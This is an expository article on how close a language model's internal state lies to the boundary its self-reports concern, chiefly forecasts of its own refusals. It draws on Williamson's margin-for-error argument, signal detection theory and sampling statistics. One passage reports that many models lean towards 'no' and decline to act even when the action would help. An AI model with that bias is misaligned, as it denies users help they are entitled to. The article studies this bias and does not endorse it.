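# Measuring how close a language model's internal state lies to the boundary its self-report is about

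## Self-reports, boundaries and the margin for error

People can ask a large language model whether it would refuse a certain request, which of two answers it favours, or whether some quantity inside it is high or low. A self-report is the model's answer to such a question about its own state, disposition or future behaviour. Each question has a boundary between the cases where the reported condition holds and the cases where it does not. Some cases lie far from this boundary and others almost on it.

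*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) includes a case of the second sort. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, at four levels of randomness with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws). When asked for a copyrighted passage, one model refused in 10 of the 20 runs, partly complied in 7, and fully complied in 3. If this model were asked whether it would refuse the request and it answered yes, there would be about an even chance that it would refuse on the next run. If it did refuse, its report would be true, but it would be odd to say that the model knew.

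### Why the same request gets different answers

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation. The model uses the last activation to compute a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature.

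If only two tokens are likely to be sampled and their logits differ by 1, the token with the higher logit is chosen 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always chooses that token, which is called greedy decoding. When one of the two tokens begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, a single draw can determine which one the user gets.

The runs are the same up to that draw, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. So before the draw, there is usually nothing in the network that settles how this particular run will end, only a tendency that makes each outcome more or less likely. "Would you refuse?" can therefore be a question about the next run or about what happens in most runs. If it is about most runs, the boundary is a refusal rate of one half, and Larsen's copyright prompt is right at that boundary.

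Researchers mostly check self-reports against behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), a model predicts some property of its reply to a hypothetical prompt, and the researchers compare the prediction with what the model does on that prompt. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other model was more capable and had trained on the same facts about the model it was predicting.

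*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) applied the method to refusals. Four models each received 300 requests in three phrasings. For each request, the model predicted whether it would refuse, then answered in a fresh context without the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behavior correctly 95.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.9%. Both were much less accurate on requests that they refused in some phrasings and granted in others.

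### Williamson's warming morning

Before these models existed, Timothy Williamson argued that self-knowledge must fail near a boundary. He published an early version of the argument in the *Journal of Philosophy* (Williamson (1996)) and the standard one in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He argues against the idea that some part of the mind is fully accessible to the person who has it. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is also in a position to know that they are. Williamson argues that hardly any condition is luminous, even those that seem like good candidates, such as being in pain or feeling cold, and that the exceptions are trivial, such as conditions that never hold.

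The argument needs one example, which Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out as follows. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing. She warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next, and by noon she feels hot. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold, so that whenever she is in a position to know it, she does know it. Number the milliseconds from 0 to n and consider four claims:

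- Luminosity: if she feels cold at moment i, then at i she knows that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows at moment i that she feels cold, then she also feels cold at moment i + 1.
- Dawn: she feels cold at moment 0.
- Noon: she does not feel cold at moment n.

These claims cannot all be true. The woman feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows that she does, and by the margin for error she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps for each later millisecond leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. The example stipulates that she feels cold at dawn and not at noon, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity. On his view, at the last moment when the woman feels cold, she does not know that she does.

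The argument does not depend on the word "cold" being vague. Srinivasan has the reader imagine a sharp boundary, where a person counts as cold if she has at least 100 units of some sensation. The difficulty remains for a person who has exactly 100.

The argument depends on the margin for error, which Williamson defends with a condition on knowledge called safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* opens with the version common to the condition's main defenders, on which a person knows a truth only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard disagree about how to state the condition precisely. In Srinivasan's example, someone looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing rain. Her true belief is not knowledge, because she would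 have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped.

The woman also cannot tell how she feels at one millisecond from how she feels at the next. If she believes that she feels cold at the last moment when this is true, she could easily have believed it a moment later, when it was false, so her belief is unsafe. For self-reports, the margin for error is the zone beside a boundary in which a report may be true but could too easily have been wrong to count as knowledge.

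### Berker's objection and Srinivasan's reply

*Luminosity Regained* (Berker, 2008) identifies a gap in this reasoning. Safety excludes only nearby false *beliefs*, not nearby falsehoods that the person doesn't believe. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she has no false belief all morning, and all her beliefs may be safe. Williamson could close the gap by adding that anyone who believes she feels cold at one moment also believes it at the next, but applying that premise repeatedly would imply that the woman still believes she feels cold at noon. The paradox of the heap has the same structure: if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain is still a heap.

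Many defenders of luminosity think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold can stop together, because they take the two to be connected by their nature. Berker needs only a weak version of this connection: if a person has done all she can to decide whether she feels cold, and believes that she does, then she does feel cold. He says that an argument against luminosity begs the question if it assumes that this is false.

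Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, had already described a mind in which it would be true, one where a single brain state is both the feeling and the belief about that feeling. Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating a belief about a present feeling as a kind of quotation that contains the feeling itself. The belief ends when the feeling does, because there is nothing left to quote.

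Srinivasan replies in two stages, first supposing that feeling and belief are separate. The argument then rests on an empirical assumption about creatures like us: if someone believes a thing in one situation, she has some disposition to believe it in a very similar one. A person who judges that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles, for example, is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. The argument doesn't depend on what the woman actually believes a millisecond later. Even if her belief stops exactly when the feeling does, she could easily have gone on believing, and that is enough to make the belief unsafe.

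Berker objected to a premise of this kind. Repeated often enough, the step implies that a person could feel scorching heat while believing that she feels cold, which he doubts is possible. Srinivasan is willing to accept that such a person is possible. She argues that the many small differences add up to a large one, so this person is too different from the woman on her ordinary morning to have any bearing on what that woman knows.

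Even if belief and feeling are bound together, confidence can outlast the feeling. Srinivasan therefore adopts Williamson's stronger safety condition, under which knowledge also requires that there be no close case in which the person is almost as confident and wrong. In her example, Henrietta watches a full glass drain and counts as believing that it is at least half empty once her confidence reaches 80%. This happens exactly when the glass is half empty, so her belief is never false. But a moment earlier she was 79% confident of a falsehood, and a person that confident will sometimes act on it.

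Berker thinks this standard is far too high. He describes someone whose confidence that she feels cold rises and falls in exact step with the feeling, and whose belief ends exactly where the feeling does. He doesn't see how she could be more reliable. Srinivasan answers with a man who watches a glass fill and whose confidence that it is at least half full matches how full it is. When the glass is plainly only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full, which is poor judgment even though his confidence follows the water level smoothly. She concedes that a creature whose confidence dropped abruptly at the boundary could be luminous, but physical systems seldom behave that way, as Berker himself observes.

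Berker's way out seems hard to apply to language models' reports about their behaviour. In Gondil's experiment the forecast and the refusal come from separate runs, so neither can consist in the other. A report on an activation in the same run comes closer, but the network still has to compute the report from that activation through further layers, which can introduce errors.

Srinivasan's assumption about dispositions has a fairly good counterpart in language models. Logits change continuously with activations, so two cases with nearly identical activations get nearly the same probability of a "yes". Greedy decoding adds an abrupt switch from always "yes" to always "no" at the point where the two logits are equal. Luminosity would need this switch to come where the model starts refusing, and nothing guarantees that it does.

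Self-reports also tend to be answers to yes-or-no questions, and one may not always know the answer even if Williamson's argument about feeling cold fails. The article *Anti-luminosity* rejects that argument but gives a simple refutation of the claim that one always knows *whether* one feels cold.

### The argument in terms of confidence

Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, put numbers on the dispute. They grade the feeling of cold from 0 (extremely hot) to 1 (extremely cold) and consider a series of situations, one for each grade. Let p be the statement that the person feels cold. They show that four principles are jointly incompatible:

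- Luminosity: if p is true, the person knows p.
- Cutoff: there is a grade c, between 0 and 1, such that p is true at grade i exactly when i > c.
- Continuity: the person's confidence in p is similar at two grades exactly when the grades differ by less than 0.02.
- Confidence Safety: if the person knows p at grade i, and her confidence in p at grade j is similar, then p is true at j.

Cutoff implies that p is true at some grade on the scale and false at the grade 0.01 below it. Continuity implies that her confidence is similar at both grades. Confidence Safety then implies that she does not know p at the upper grade, although p is true there, so Luminosity fails.

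Unlike Srinivasan, Goldstein and Waxman go on to reject Confidence Safety. They think that luminosity fails without it. On their account, confidence in p is the chance that a person relies on p in practical reasoning, taken over nearby situations, and an ideally reliable person relies on p in exactly those nearby situations where p is true. Let "nearby" mean within a distance d on the scale, and let all grades be equally likely. Her confidence at grade i is then

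(i + d − c) / 2d

whenever the cutoff c lies within d of i. Further out it is 0 on the warm side and 1 on the cold side. So her confidence climbs in a straight line across a band of width 2d and passes one half at the boundary. Put c at 0.7 and d at 0.1. At grade 0.72 she feels cold, and her confidence that she does is 0.6. If knowledge takes a confidence above 0.7, she starts to feel cold just above grade 0.70 and starts to know it just above 0.74. The exact figures depend on simplifying assumptions, but in this model any threshold above one half leaves a gap of this kind.

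She relies on p exactly where p is true, so she never makes a mistake, but she still lacks knowledge in a range of cases next to the boundary.

### From "not known" to "more often wrong"

An experimenter who tests this idea on a language model can count false reports, but true reports that aren't knowledge look like every other correct answer in her data. So she can't predict error rates from the margin-for-error principle alone. She also has to assume that the reporter is noisy in a particular way.

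Let x be the signed distance of a case from the boundary, positive where the condition holds and negative where it does not. In the simplest version of that assumption, the report depends on an imperfect reading of x, equal to x plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is "yes" when the reading is above zero. The probability of a false report is then Φ(−|x|/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% at the boundary, about 16% at a distance of σ and about 2% at 2σ.

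If σ is zero, the reporter makes no errors at any distance. A short test may also find no errors by luck, even though the reporter could easily have made some. On Srinivasan's account, the reports nearest the boundary would then still not count as knowledge. Other faults produce different patterns of error. A reporter that garbles one answer in twenty regardless of the question errs equally often at every distance, and one that switches from "yes" to "no" in the wrong place errs in one direction.

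Language models add a complication that is absent from the case of the warming woman, who at any given moment either feels cold or doesn't. If a model refuses a request in half its runs, a forecast has no settled outcome to match, and even a perfect reading of the model's tendency will often look wrong when the experimenter scores it against a single run. Gondil attributes the drop in accuracy near the boundary more to this variable behaviour than to failed introspection.

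With three phrasings, a request with a mixed record is one that the model refused in one or two of them. A forecaster that gave the same answer for all three phrasings of such a request could be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66% on the requests that it mostly granted and 69% on those that it mostly refused, about what it would have scored by predicting each request's majority outcome for every phrasing. Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% and 79%, so its forecasts must have tracked the phrasing to some degree.

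Three phrasings are also too few to estimate how common such cases are. Three complete trials can only give refusal rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, yet Gondil concluded that models are rarely in real doubt after finding almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60%. With 20 runs per prompt, Larsen found that for 7.9% of prompts, the most frequent of the three outcomes (refusal, partial answer, compliance) made up only 40 to 60% of the runs.

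The result also depends on whether the experimenter takes the boundary from human labels or from the model's behaviour. Gondil had graded the requests for harm in advance, and Claude Sonnet 4 made more errors on the "likely harmful" requests (20.7%) than on the "borderline" ones (9.0%). But the model refused 57% of the "likely harmful" requests and only 0.3% of the "borderline" ones, so its actual boundary was closer to the requests labelled "likely harmful". The higher error rate on those requests is therefore consistent with errors gathering near the boundary.

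It remains difficult to say what "close" means. In the philosophical argument, a case is close if it could easily have been the actual one. Williamson (2009) holds in *Probability and Danger* that safety is modal, not probabilistic, so a case's being close does not imply any particular frequency. He also does not think anyone can define closeness independently of knowledge. According to Srinivasan, he accepts that judgments about which cases are similar enough will rely on judgments about what people know.

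Philosophers can perhaps accept that circularity, but an experimenter can't. If she classified a case as near the boundary because reports about it tend to be false, false reports would be more common near the boundary by definition. She needs to measure a case's distance from the boundary without using the errors in the reports.

She could run the model again with different random draws, reword the request, or push the activations slightly and see whether the answer changes. Each test gives "could easily have been otherwise" a definite meaning, but there is no reason to expect the tests always to agree. Even a single test can give very different results under different settings. When Larsen ran Llama 3.1 8B with five seeds, the outcome varied for 5.1% of the prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

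## Three error patterns that a distance measure must separate

An experimenter who resamples or rewords a request gets a number. Before she can treat it as a distance, she has to decide which boundary her question defines, which side of that boundary counts as positive, and what unit to use.

### Boundary, sign and unit

Whether a question is about the next output or about most outputs matters most for requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Suppose one token decides between a refusal and an answer, the logits of the two candidates differ by m, and the temperature is 1. A model that always predicts the likelier outcome makes no errors about the majority. Scored against the next output, the same predictions are wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 50% at m = 0, 27% at 1, 12% at 2 and 5% at 3. Errors would be most common at the boundary even though no forecaster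 could do better. Gondil combined the two boundaries by scoring each forecast against one fresh response but grouping the requests by refusal rate.

Some questions are about an activation instead of an output. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave Llama and Qwen models sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. They averaged the activations over each sentence and projected the average onto a chosen direction to get one number per sentence. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. Each prompt contained a series of labelled sentences, followed by a new one for the model to label.

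The sentence's value minus the median is a natural signed distance here. But the median depends on which sentences the researchers chose, so nothing special has to happen inside the network at the median. If they added many sentences with high values, the median would rise, and a sentence could end up on the other side of it even though its activation had not changed.

The sign of the distance is positive where the condition in the question holds, so it reverses when the experimenter asks "Would you comply?" instead of "Would you refuse?". A model that predicts refusal too often gives false "no" answers to the first question and false "yes" answers to the second. If the experimenter pools these answers without recoding them, the model's consistent bias towards predicting refusal will look like errors on both sides of the boundary.

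The size of any shift or spread in the errors depends on the unit of distance, so neither means much until the experimenter has stated the unit. For example, refusal rates of 99% and 99.99% are about one percentage point apart, but their log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) are 4.6 and 9.2. Changing the unit this way doesn't change the kind of error pattern, as long as the boundary stays at zero and the cases stay in order. Errors that were equally common at every distance remain so, and errors that became rarer away from the boundary still do.

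### The error curve

The error curve e(x) gives the probability that the report is wrong for a case at signed distance x. Its simplest forms are these:

- Uniform noise: e(x) = ε at every distance.
- Systematic bias: the report is "yes" exactly when x > s, although the true boundary is at 0. If s is positive, e(x) = 1 for 0 < x ≤ s and e(x) = 0 everywhere else.
- Error clustering: the report follows the noisy reading of x described earlier, so e(x) = Φ(−|x|/σ).

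A real reporter may have all of these faults at once. Its probability of saying "yes" is then ε + (1 − 2ε)Φ((x − s)/σ). Fitting that curve to real data raises further problems.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys similar error patterns in mislabelled training data, where the recorded label takes the place of the self-report. Under random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability. Under class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class but not on distance from the boundary. Under Tsybakov noise, the probability can come arbitrarily close to one half, typically near the boundary, but only a limited number of examples can have such high rates.

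None of this requires the normal curve. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) calls noise "boundary-consistent" whenever the flip rate never falls as cases approach the boundary from either side. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) uses an even weaker condition. It allows any error rate in a wide buffer around the boundary and limits the rate only outside the buffer, with a limit that shrinks with distance. This condition is useful for training a classifier, but a biased reporter also meets it if all its errors fall inside the buffer.

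### A thousand cases and a hundred errors

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 cases spread evenly from −5 to +5, or 100 per unit of distance, and tests three reporters on them. The first gives a wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of the case, so it makes about 100 errors. The second says "yes" only above +1, so it gets the 100 cases between 0 and +1 wrong. The third reads the distance with normal noise of σ = 1.25. Its expected number of errors is 100 times the area under its error curve, which is also almost exactly 100.

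All three are 90% accurate, but their error rates at particular distances are very different:

| Signed distance | Uniform noise (10%) | Systematic bias (shift of +1) | Error clustering (σ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10% | 0% | 0.8% |
| −2 | 10% | 0% | 5.5% |
| −1 | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| −0.5 | 10% | 0% | 34% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 10% | 100% | 34% |
| +1 | 10% | 100% | 21% |
| +2 | 10% | 0% | 5.5% |
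| +3 | 10% | 0% | 0.8% |

In the clustering column, few of the 1,000 cases have a high error rate. About 63 are wrong at least 40% of the time, and about 31 are wrong at least 45% of the time. Halving the gap to 50%, from 10 percentage points to 5, halves the number of cases. Tsybakov noise requires this kind of limit on how many cases have error rates near 50%.

If the experimenter ignores the sign of the distance, she can't easily tell bias from clustering. Of the 200 cases within one unit of the boundary, the biased reporter gets 100 wrong and the noisy reporter about 70, compared with 20 for uniform noise. For both reporters, the error rate is high near the boundary and falls with distance. When she includes the sign, all of the biased reporter's errors are on the positive side, while the noisy reporter has about 35 on each side.

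Even a signed curve can mislead if it pools several wordings of the question. Suppose one wording moves the report's switching point to +1 and another moves it to −1. Half of all reports within one unit of the boundary are then wrong, on both sides, although neither wording adds randomness. If the shifts from many wordings are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the pooled curve is exactly Φ(−|x|/σ). The experimenter would have to plot each wording separately to discover that the apparent noise was a collection of biases.

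### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers often summarise yes-or-no reports with two numbers from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Let H be the hit rate, the share of "yes" reports among cases where the condition holds. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of "yes" reports among cases where it doesn't. With z as the inverse of Φ,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

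The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reports separate the two kinds of case. The criterion, c, measures their bias towards one answer. It is positive when the bias is towards "no" and negative when it is towards "yes".

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the model behind these formulas for a memory test. Each item produces a signal with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 if the person has seen the item before and on −d′/2 if not. The person answers "yes" when the signal exceeds c, so H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

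When d′ = 2 and c = 0, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. Raising c to 0.5 makes the reporter reluctant and lowers these rates to 69% and 7%. Lowering c to −0.5 makes it eager and raises them to 93% and 31%. If the two kinds of case are equally common, both reporters are 81% accurate, but the reluctant one's errors are mostly misses and the eager one's are mostly false alarms.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) reports a pair like this on When2Call, a benchmark about when a model should use a tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have (c = 0.76), and Phi called it on most examples (c = −0.64). Gondil found that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 when forecasting its own refusals (3.29 against 2.40), but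 was less accurate because it was strongly biased towards predicting refusal.

The error curve is still needed alongside d′ and c, because different error patterns can give the same values of both. In the 1,000-case example, uniform noise and error clustering both give a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so both have d′ = 2.56 and c = 0.

The biased reporter has a hit rate of 80% and no false alarms. Because z(0) is minus infinity, its d′ and c are both infinite. The usual remedy, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to refusals, is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. That gives d′ = 3.93 and c = 1.13. With ten times as many cases and the same behaviour, the values would be 4.56 and 1.44, so the corrected values depend partly on the size of the test.

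A reporter could also lean towards "no" without shifting its switching point. If it randomly changed 20% of its correct "yes" answers to "no", it would also have a hit rate of 80% and no false alarms, and so the same d′ and c as the biased reporter. But its errors would fall evenly across the whole positive side instead of clustering between 0 and +1.

Dong and colleagues built a set of questions in which a rule fixes the distance from the boundary between "yes" and "no". In one, a room is very dry, two steps below normal, and someone proposes using a humidifier that adds two steps. The score is the number of steps by which the action brings the room closer to normal, here +2, and the correct answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps would leave the room five steps from normal, for a score of −3. These questions don't ask for self-reports,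 but their scale has a fixed boundary, sign and unit, which self-report studies also need.

Twenty-one models gave results clear enough to place their criterion within the range of scores. None of them said "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and the median model said it only about half the time when the action would help. Their misses were about as common far from the boundary as near it, which looks much more like a one-sided error rate than a displaced switching point. A smooth curve fitted to the same answers still crosses 50% at some score, which was above zero for 18 of the 21 models. In nine of them, the actual rate of "yes" never reached 50%. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of the crossing point.

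Part of the models' apparent reluctance to act came from a preference for answering "no". The researchers also asked 16 models reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the person should act. For four of these models, the preference accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance. The other twelve were still reluctant to act after the researchers removed the effect of this preference.

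Both d′ and c also depend on which cases the experimenter includes, which is why Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks with yes-or-no labels. For example, the noisy reporter with σ = 1.25 switches in exactly the right place. If the test keeps all 500 negative cases but only the 100 positive ones nearest the boundary, the hit rate falls to 65%, the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, and c rises from 0 to 0.45. The reporter now appears biased against answering "yes", but only because the remaining positive cases are harder.

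If the test instead keeps only the cases between −2 and +2, the same reporter's d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.45, whereas under uniform noise it would stay at 2.56. A drop in d′ near the boundary is therefore some evidence against uniform noise, provided the experimenter scores the reports against a settled fact rather than a single output that could vary.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally in the two kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small open models answering factual questions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. When the spreads differ, d′ changes as the criterion moves, even if the underlying ability stays the same. Contrary to Cacioli's expectation,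 a higher temperature changed both the criterion and the measured sensitivity, because temperature affects which answer the model gives as well as its confidence in it. Comparisons of d′ are therefore safer at a single temperature.

### Margins of different widths

The clustering formula uses one value of σ for every case, but some cases may be harder to read than others at the same distance from the boundary. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) considers a similar problem, in which someone looks from far away at an unmarked dial with a single hand. In the paper's simplest model, she knows the hand's position only to within h steps, and h is the same wherever the hand points.

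This h differs from the σ of a noisy reading. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* points out that with ordinary errors of observation, the range of possible positions would be centred on where the hand appears to be. If h is 2 and a hand at 23 appears to be at 21, the range would run from 19 to 23, not from 21 to 25. Williamson's richer model separates the real position from the apparent one and widens the margin by the difference between them. If h is 5 and a hand at 20 appears to be at 23, the observer knows only that it is within 8 steps of 23, between 15 and 31. Her margin can therefore change from one look to the next even if the hand doesn't move.

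In *Uncertainty About Evidence*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019) let the position and the margin vary separately. The minute hand is at c minutes, where c is between 0 and 30, and a number μ between 0 and 1 sets how imprecise the observation is. The observation locates the hand between (1 − μ)c and (1 − μ)c + 30μ, an interval 30μ minutes long.

Suppose the hand is at 15 and the question is whether it is past 10. With μ = 0.3, the interval runs from 10.5 to 19.5, so the observer can tell that it is. With μ = 0.4, the interval runs from 9 to 21, so she can't, even though the hand is still five minutes past the boundary. An observer who has no idea what μ is knows even less, because she can rely only on what would follow at every level of precision. In this model, she knows only that the hand is somewhere in the right half.

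For self-reports, the equivalent is a σ that differs between cases at the same distance. Suppose that half of the 1,000 cases have σ = 0.5 and the other half σ = 2. The average σ is still 1.25, and there are still about 100 errors, but the error rates at distances of 1, 2 and 3 are 17%, 7.9% and 3.3%, instead of the 21%, 5.5% and 0.8% expected if every case had σ = 1.25. An experimenter who assumed a single σ could mistake the longer tail for a little uniform noise. Pooling the cases also hides how much they differ, since at a distance of 1 a report has a 2.3% chance of being wrong if σ = 0.5 and a 31% chance if σ = 2.

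Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, object to models in which the position and the margin vary independently. Someone who sees the hand somewhere around 20 can often tell that her eyesight isn't good enough to rule out 20 or 19. If position and margin were independent, she could not know this. Suppose the hand is at 20 and her margin is 10. For all she knows, the hand is at 30 and her margin is 9, in which case she could rule out 20. They propose instead that the margin widens as the hand gets further from a best-case position.

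A margin can also grow with the quantity being judged. In *Margins and Errors*, Weatherson says that if he estimated a building's height by eye, he would make no error with one or two storeys but could be off by more than ten storeys with a skyscraper.

If self-reports behaved like this, and σ grew with distance from the boundary, errors would remain fairly common even far from it. With σ = 0.5 + 0.5|x|, for example, the error rate is 16% at a distance of 1 and 6.7% at 3, and it never drops below 2.3%. Far from the boundary, this reporter would look much like one that garbles about one answer in 44 at random.

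## Repeated sampling as a measure of distance

The most direct way to measure how close a case is to the boundary is to send the model the same request many times, each time in a new conversation, and classify every response as a refusal or an answer. If the model refuses in 14 of 20 runs, its estimated refusal rate p is 0.7, and its sampling consistency (the share of runs with the more common result) is 70%. If the boundary is a refusal rate of 0.5, the signed distance is p − 0.5, or +0.2. The method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on commercial models whose logits and activations outsiders can't see.

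Each run needs a new conversation because earlier answers can influence later ones. If a model's forecast of its own behaviour is still in the conversation, the model can make it come true without any self-knowledge.

### How many runs are enough

With n independent runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. At p = 0.7, that is 0.14 with 10 runs and 0.05 with 100. The closer a case is to the boundary, the more runs it takes to tell which side it is on. The experimenter needs 21 runs for a true rate of 0.7 to be two standard errors from one half, 96 runs for a rate of 0.6 and 396 for a rate of 0.55.

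Far from the boundary, a small sample can miss the rarer result. After n identical results, the 95% upper bound on the rate of the other result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten refusals in a row are therefore still consistent with the model answering up to 26% of the time.

| Runs | Standard error at p = 0.7 | Upper bound on the other result after identical runs | Average sampling consistency when the true rate is one half |
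|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 63% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 26% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 14% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% | 54% |

The last column shows a bias in sampling consistency. Even if the true rate is exactly one half, one result will usually outnumber the other by chance, so a case on the boundary looks further away than it is. The signed distance p − 0.5 doesn't have this bias, because chance errors in the two directions cancel on average.

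If a model refuses one request 99% of the time and another 99.99% of the time, 20 runs of each will probably all end in refusal. Repeated sampling can therefore rank cases near the boundary, but not those far from it. Lowering the temperature pushes every rate towards 0 or 1, so repeated sampling can rank fewer cases.

Larsen checked how often a small sample gives the same majority result as all 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority for 92.5% of prompts, three runs for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. But 68% of the prompts gave the same result in all 20 runs, so a single run always matches the majority on those. On the other 32%, a single run differed from the majority about 23% of the time.

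A few runs are also a poor way to select cases near the boundary. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model that has just refused a large request is more willing to grant a smaller one. Part of the study used requests that a model had granted in some of four runs and refused in others. The models had complied in 42.3% of those runs, but in only 23.1% when Jordan ran the requests again. Some of the requests were ones that a model nearly always refuses but happened to grant once, so an experimenter needs new runs to measure the cases she has selected.

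### What counts as a refusal

A person or, more often, another model has to label each response. Larsen used two model judges, which agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labelled. Over the 20 runs, 32% of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B got more than one label from one judge, and 27.3% did from the other. A judge can also label identical responses differently. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B produced exactly the same text five times at temperature 0, and the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts.

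If the judge mislabels the same fraction ε of refusals and non-refusals, the measured refusal rate's distance from one half is 1 − 2ε times the true distance. Random labelling errors therefore make clear cases look slightly unstable. With ε = 5%, a request that the model always refuses appears to have a refusal rate of 95%.

The position of the boundary depends on how partial answers are classified. One of Larsen's prompts got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. Its refusal rate is 10% if partial answers count as compliance and 65% if they count as refusals, so the classification determines which side of the boundary the prompt is on.

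### Random draws, wording and context

When a model receives the same text repeatedly, its responses differ only because of random draws and small rounding differences in the hardware. Rounding alone can change the response, even at temperature 0. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

Paraphrasing the request adds variation that a forecaster can partly predict. Suppose a model refuses three wordings of a request 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. Its average refusal rate is 50%, the same as if it refused every wording half the time. But a forecaster who can see the wording could be right 77% of the time in the first case and only 50% of the time in the second.

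The total variance p(1 − p) is the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the wordings' rates. With the uneven wordings, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.14 within and 0.11 between. The experimenter needs several runs of each wording to separate the two, because one run of each gives only the total.

Changing the wording can also test an answer's stability with little computation. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, asked an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, factual questions, then asked again with the answer already started with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be". On one set of questions, the model gave a consistent answer in 88% of cases where it had been right and 45% where it had been wrong. Confident phrases such as "It must be" separated right from wrong answers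 about as well. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the test measured how easily a few added words could change the answer rather than how often random sampling would.

A refusal rate describes a request in a particular context, because earlier messages in the conversation can change the rate substantially. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions that called for a negative opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture, and ran each question ten times. When the conversation began with a harmless question on the same topic, all nine models answered less often, by 17.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5 mini's compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. On requests from public benchmarks, a harmless opening question had no such effect.

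This complicates any test of forecasts, because asking for a forecast changes the context. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour, within a session and across separate sessions. The match was weaker across sessions. It disappeared for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) but hardly changed for honesty about confidence.

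### Gondil's forecasts by refusal rate

Gondil's April 2026 study comes closest so far to giving an error curve for reports about refusal. The requests covered ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. With each forecast of its response, the model also rated its confidence and the harm, both from 1 to 5. An automated classifier labelled the later response as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted both kinds of refusal as refusing. A request's refusal rate was the share of its phrasings that the model refused. The table gives the accuracy of the forecasts.

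| Refusal rate of the request | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

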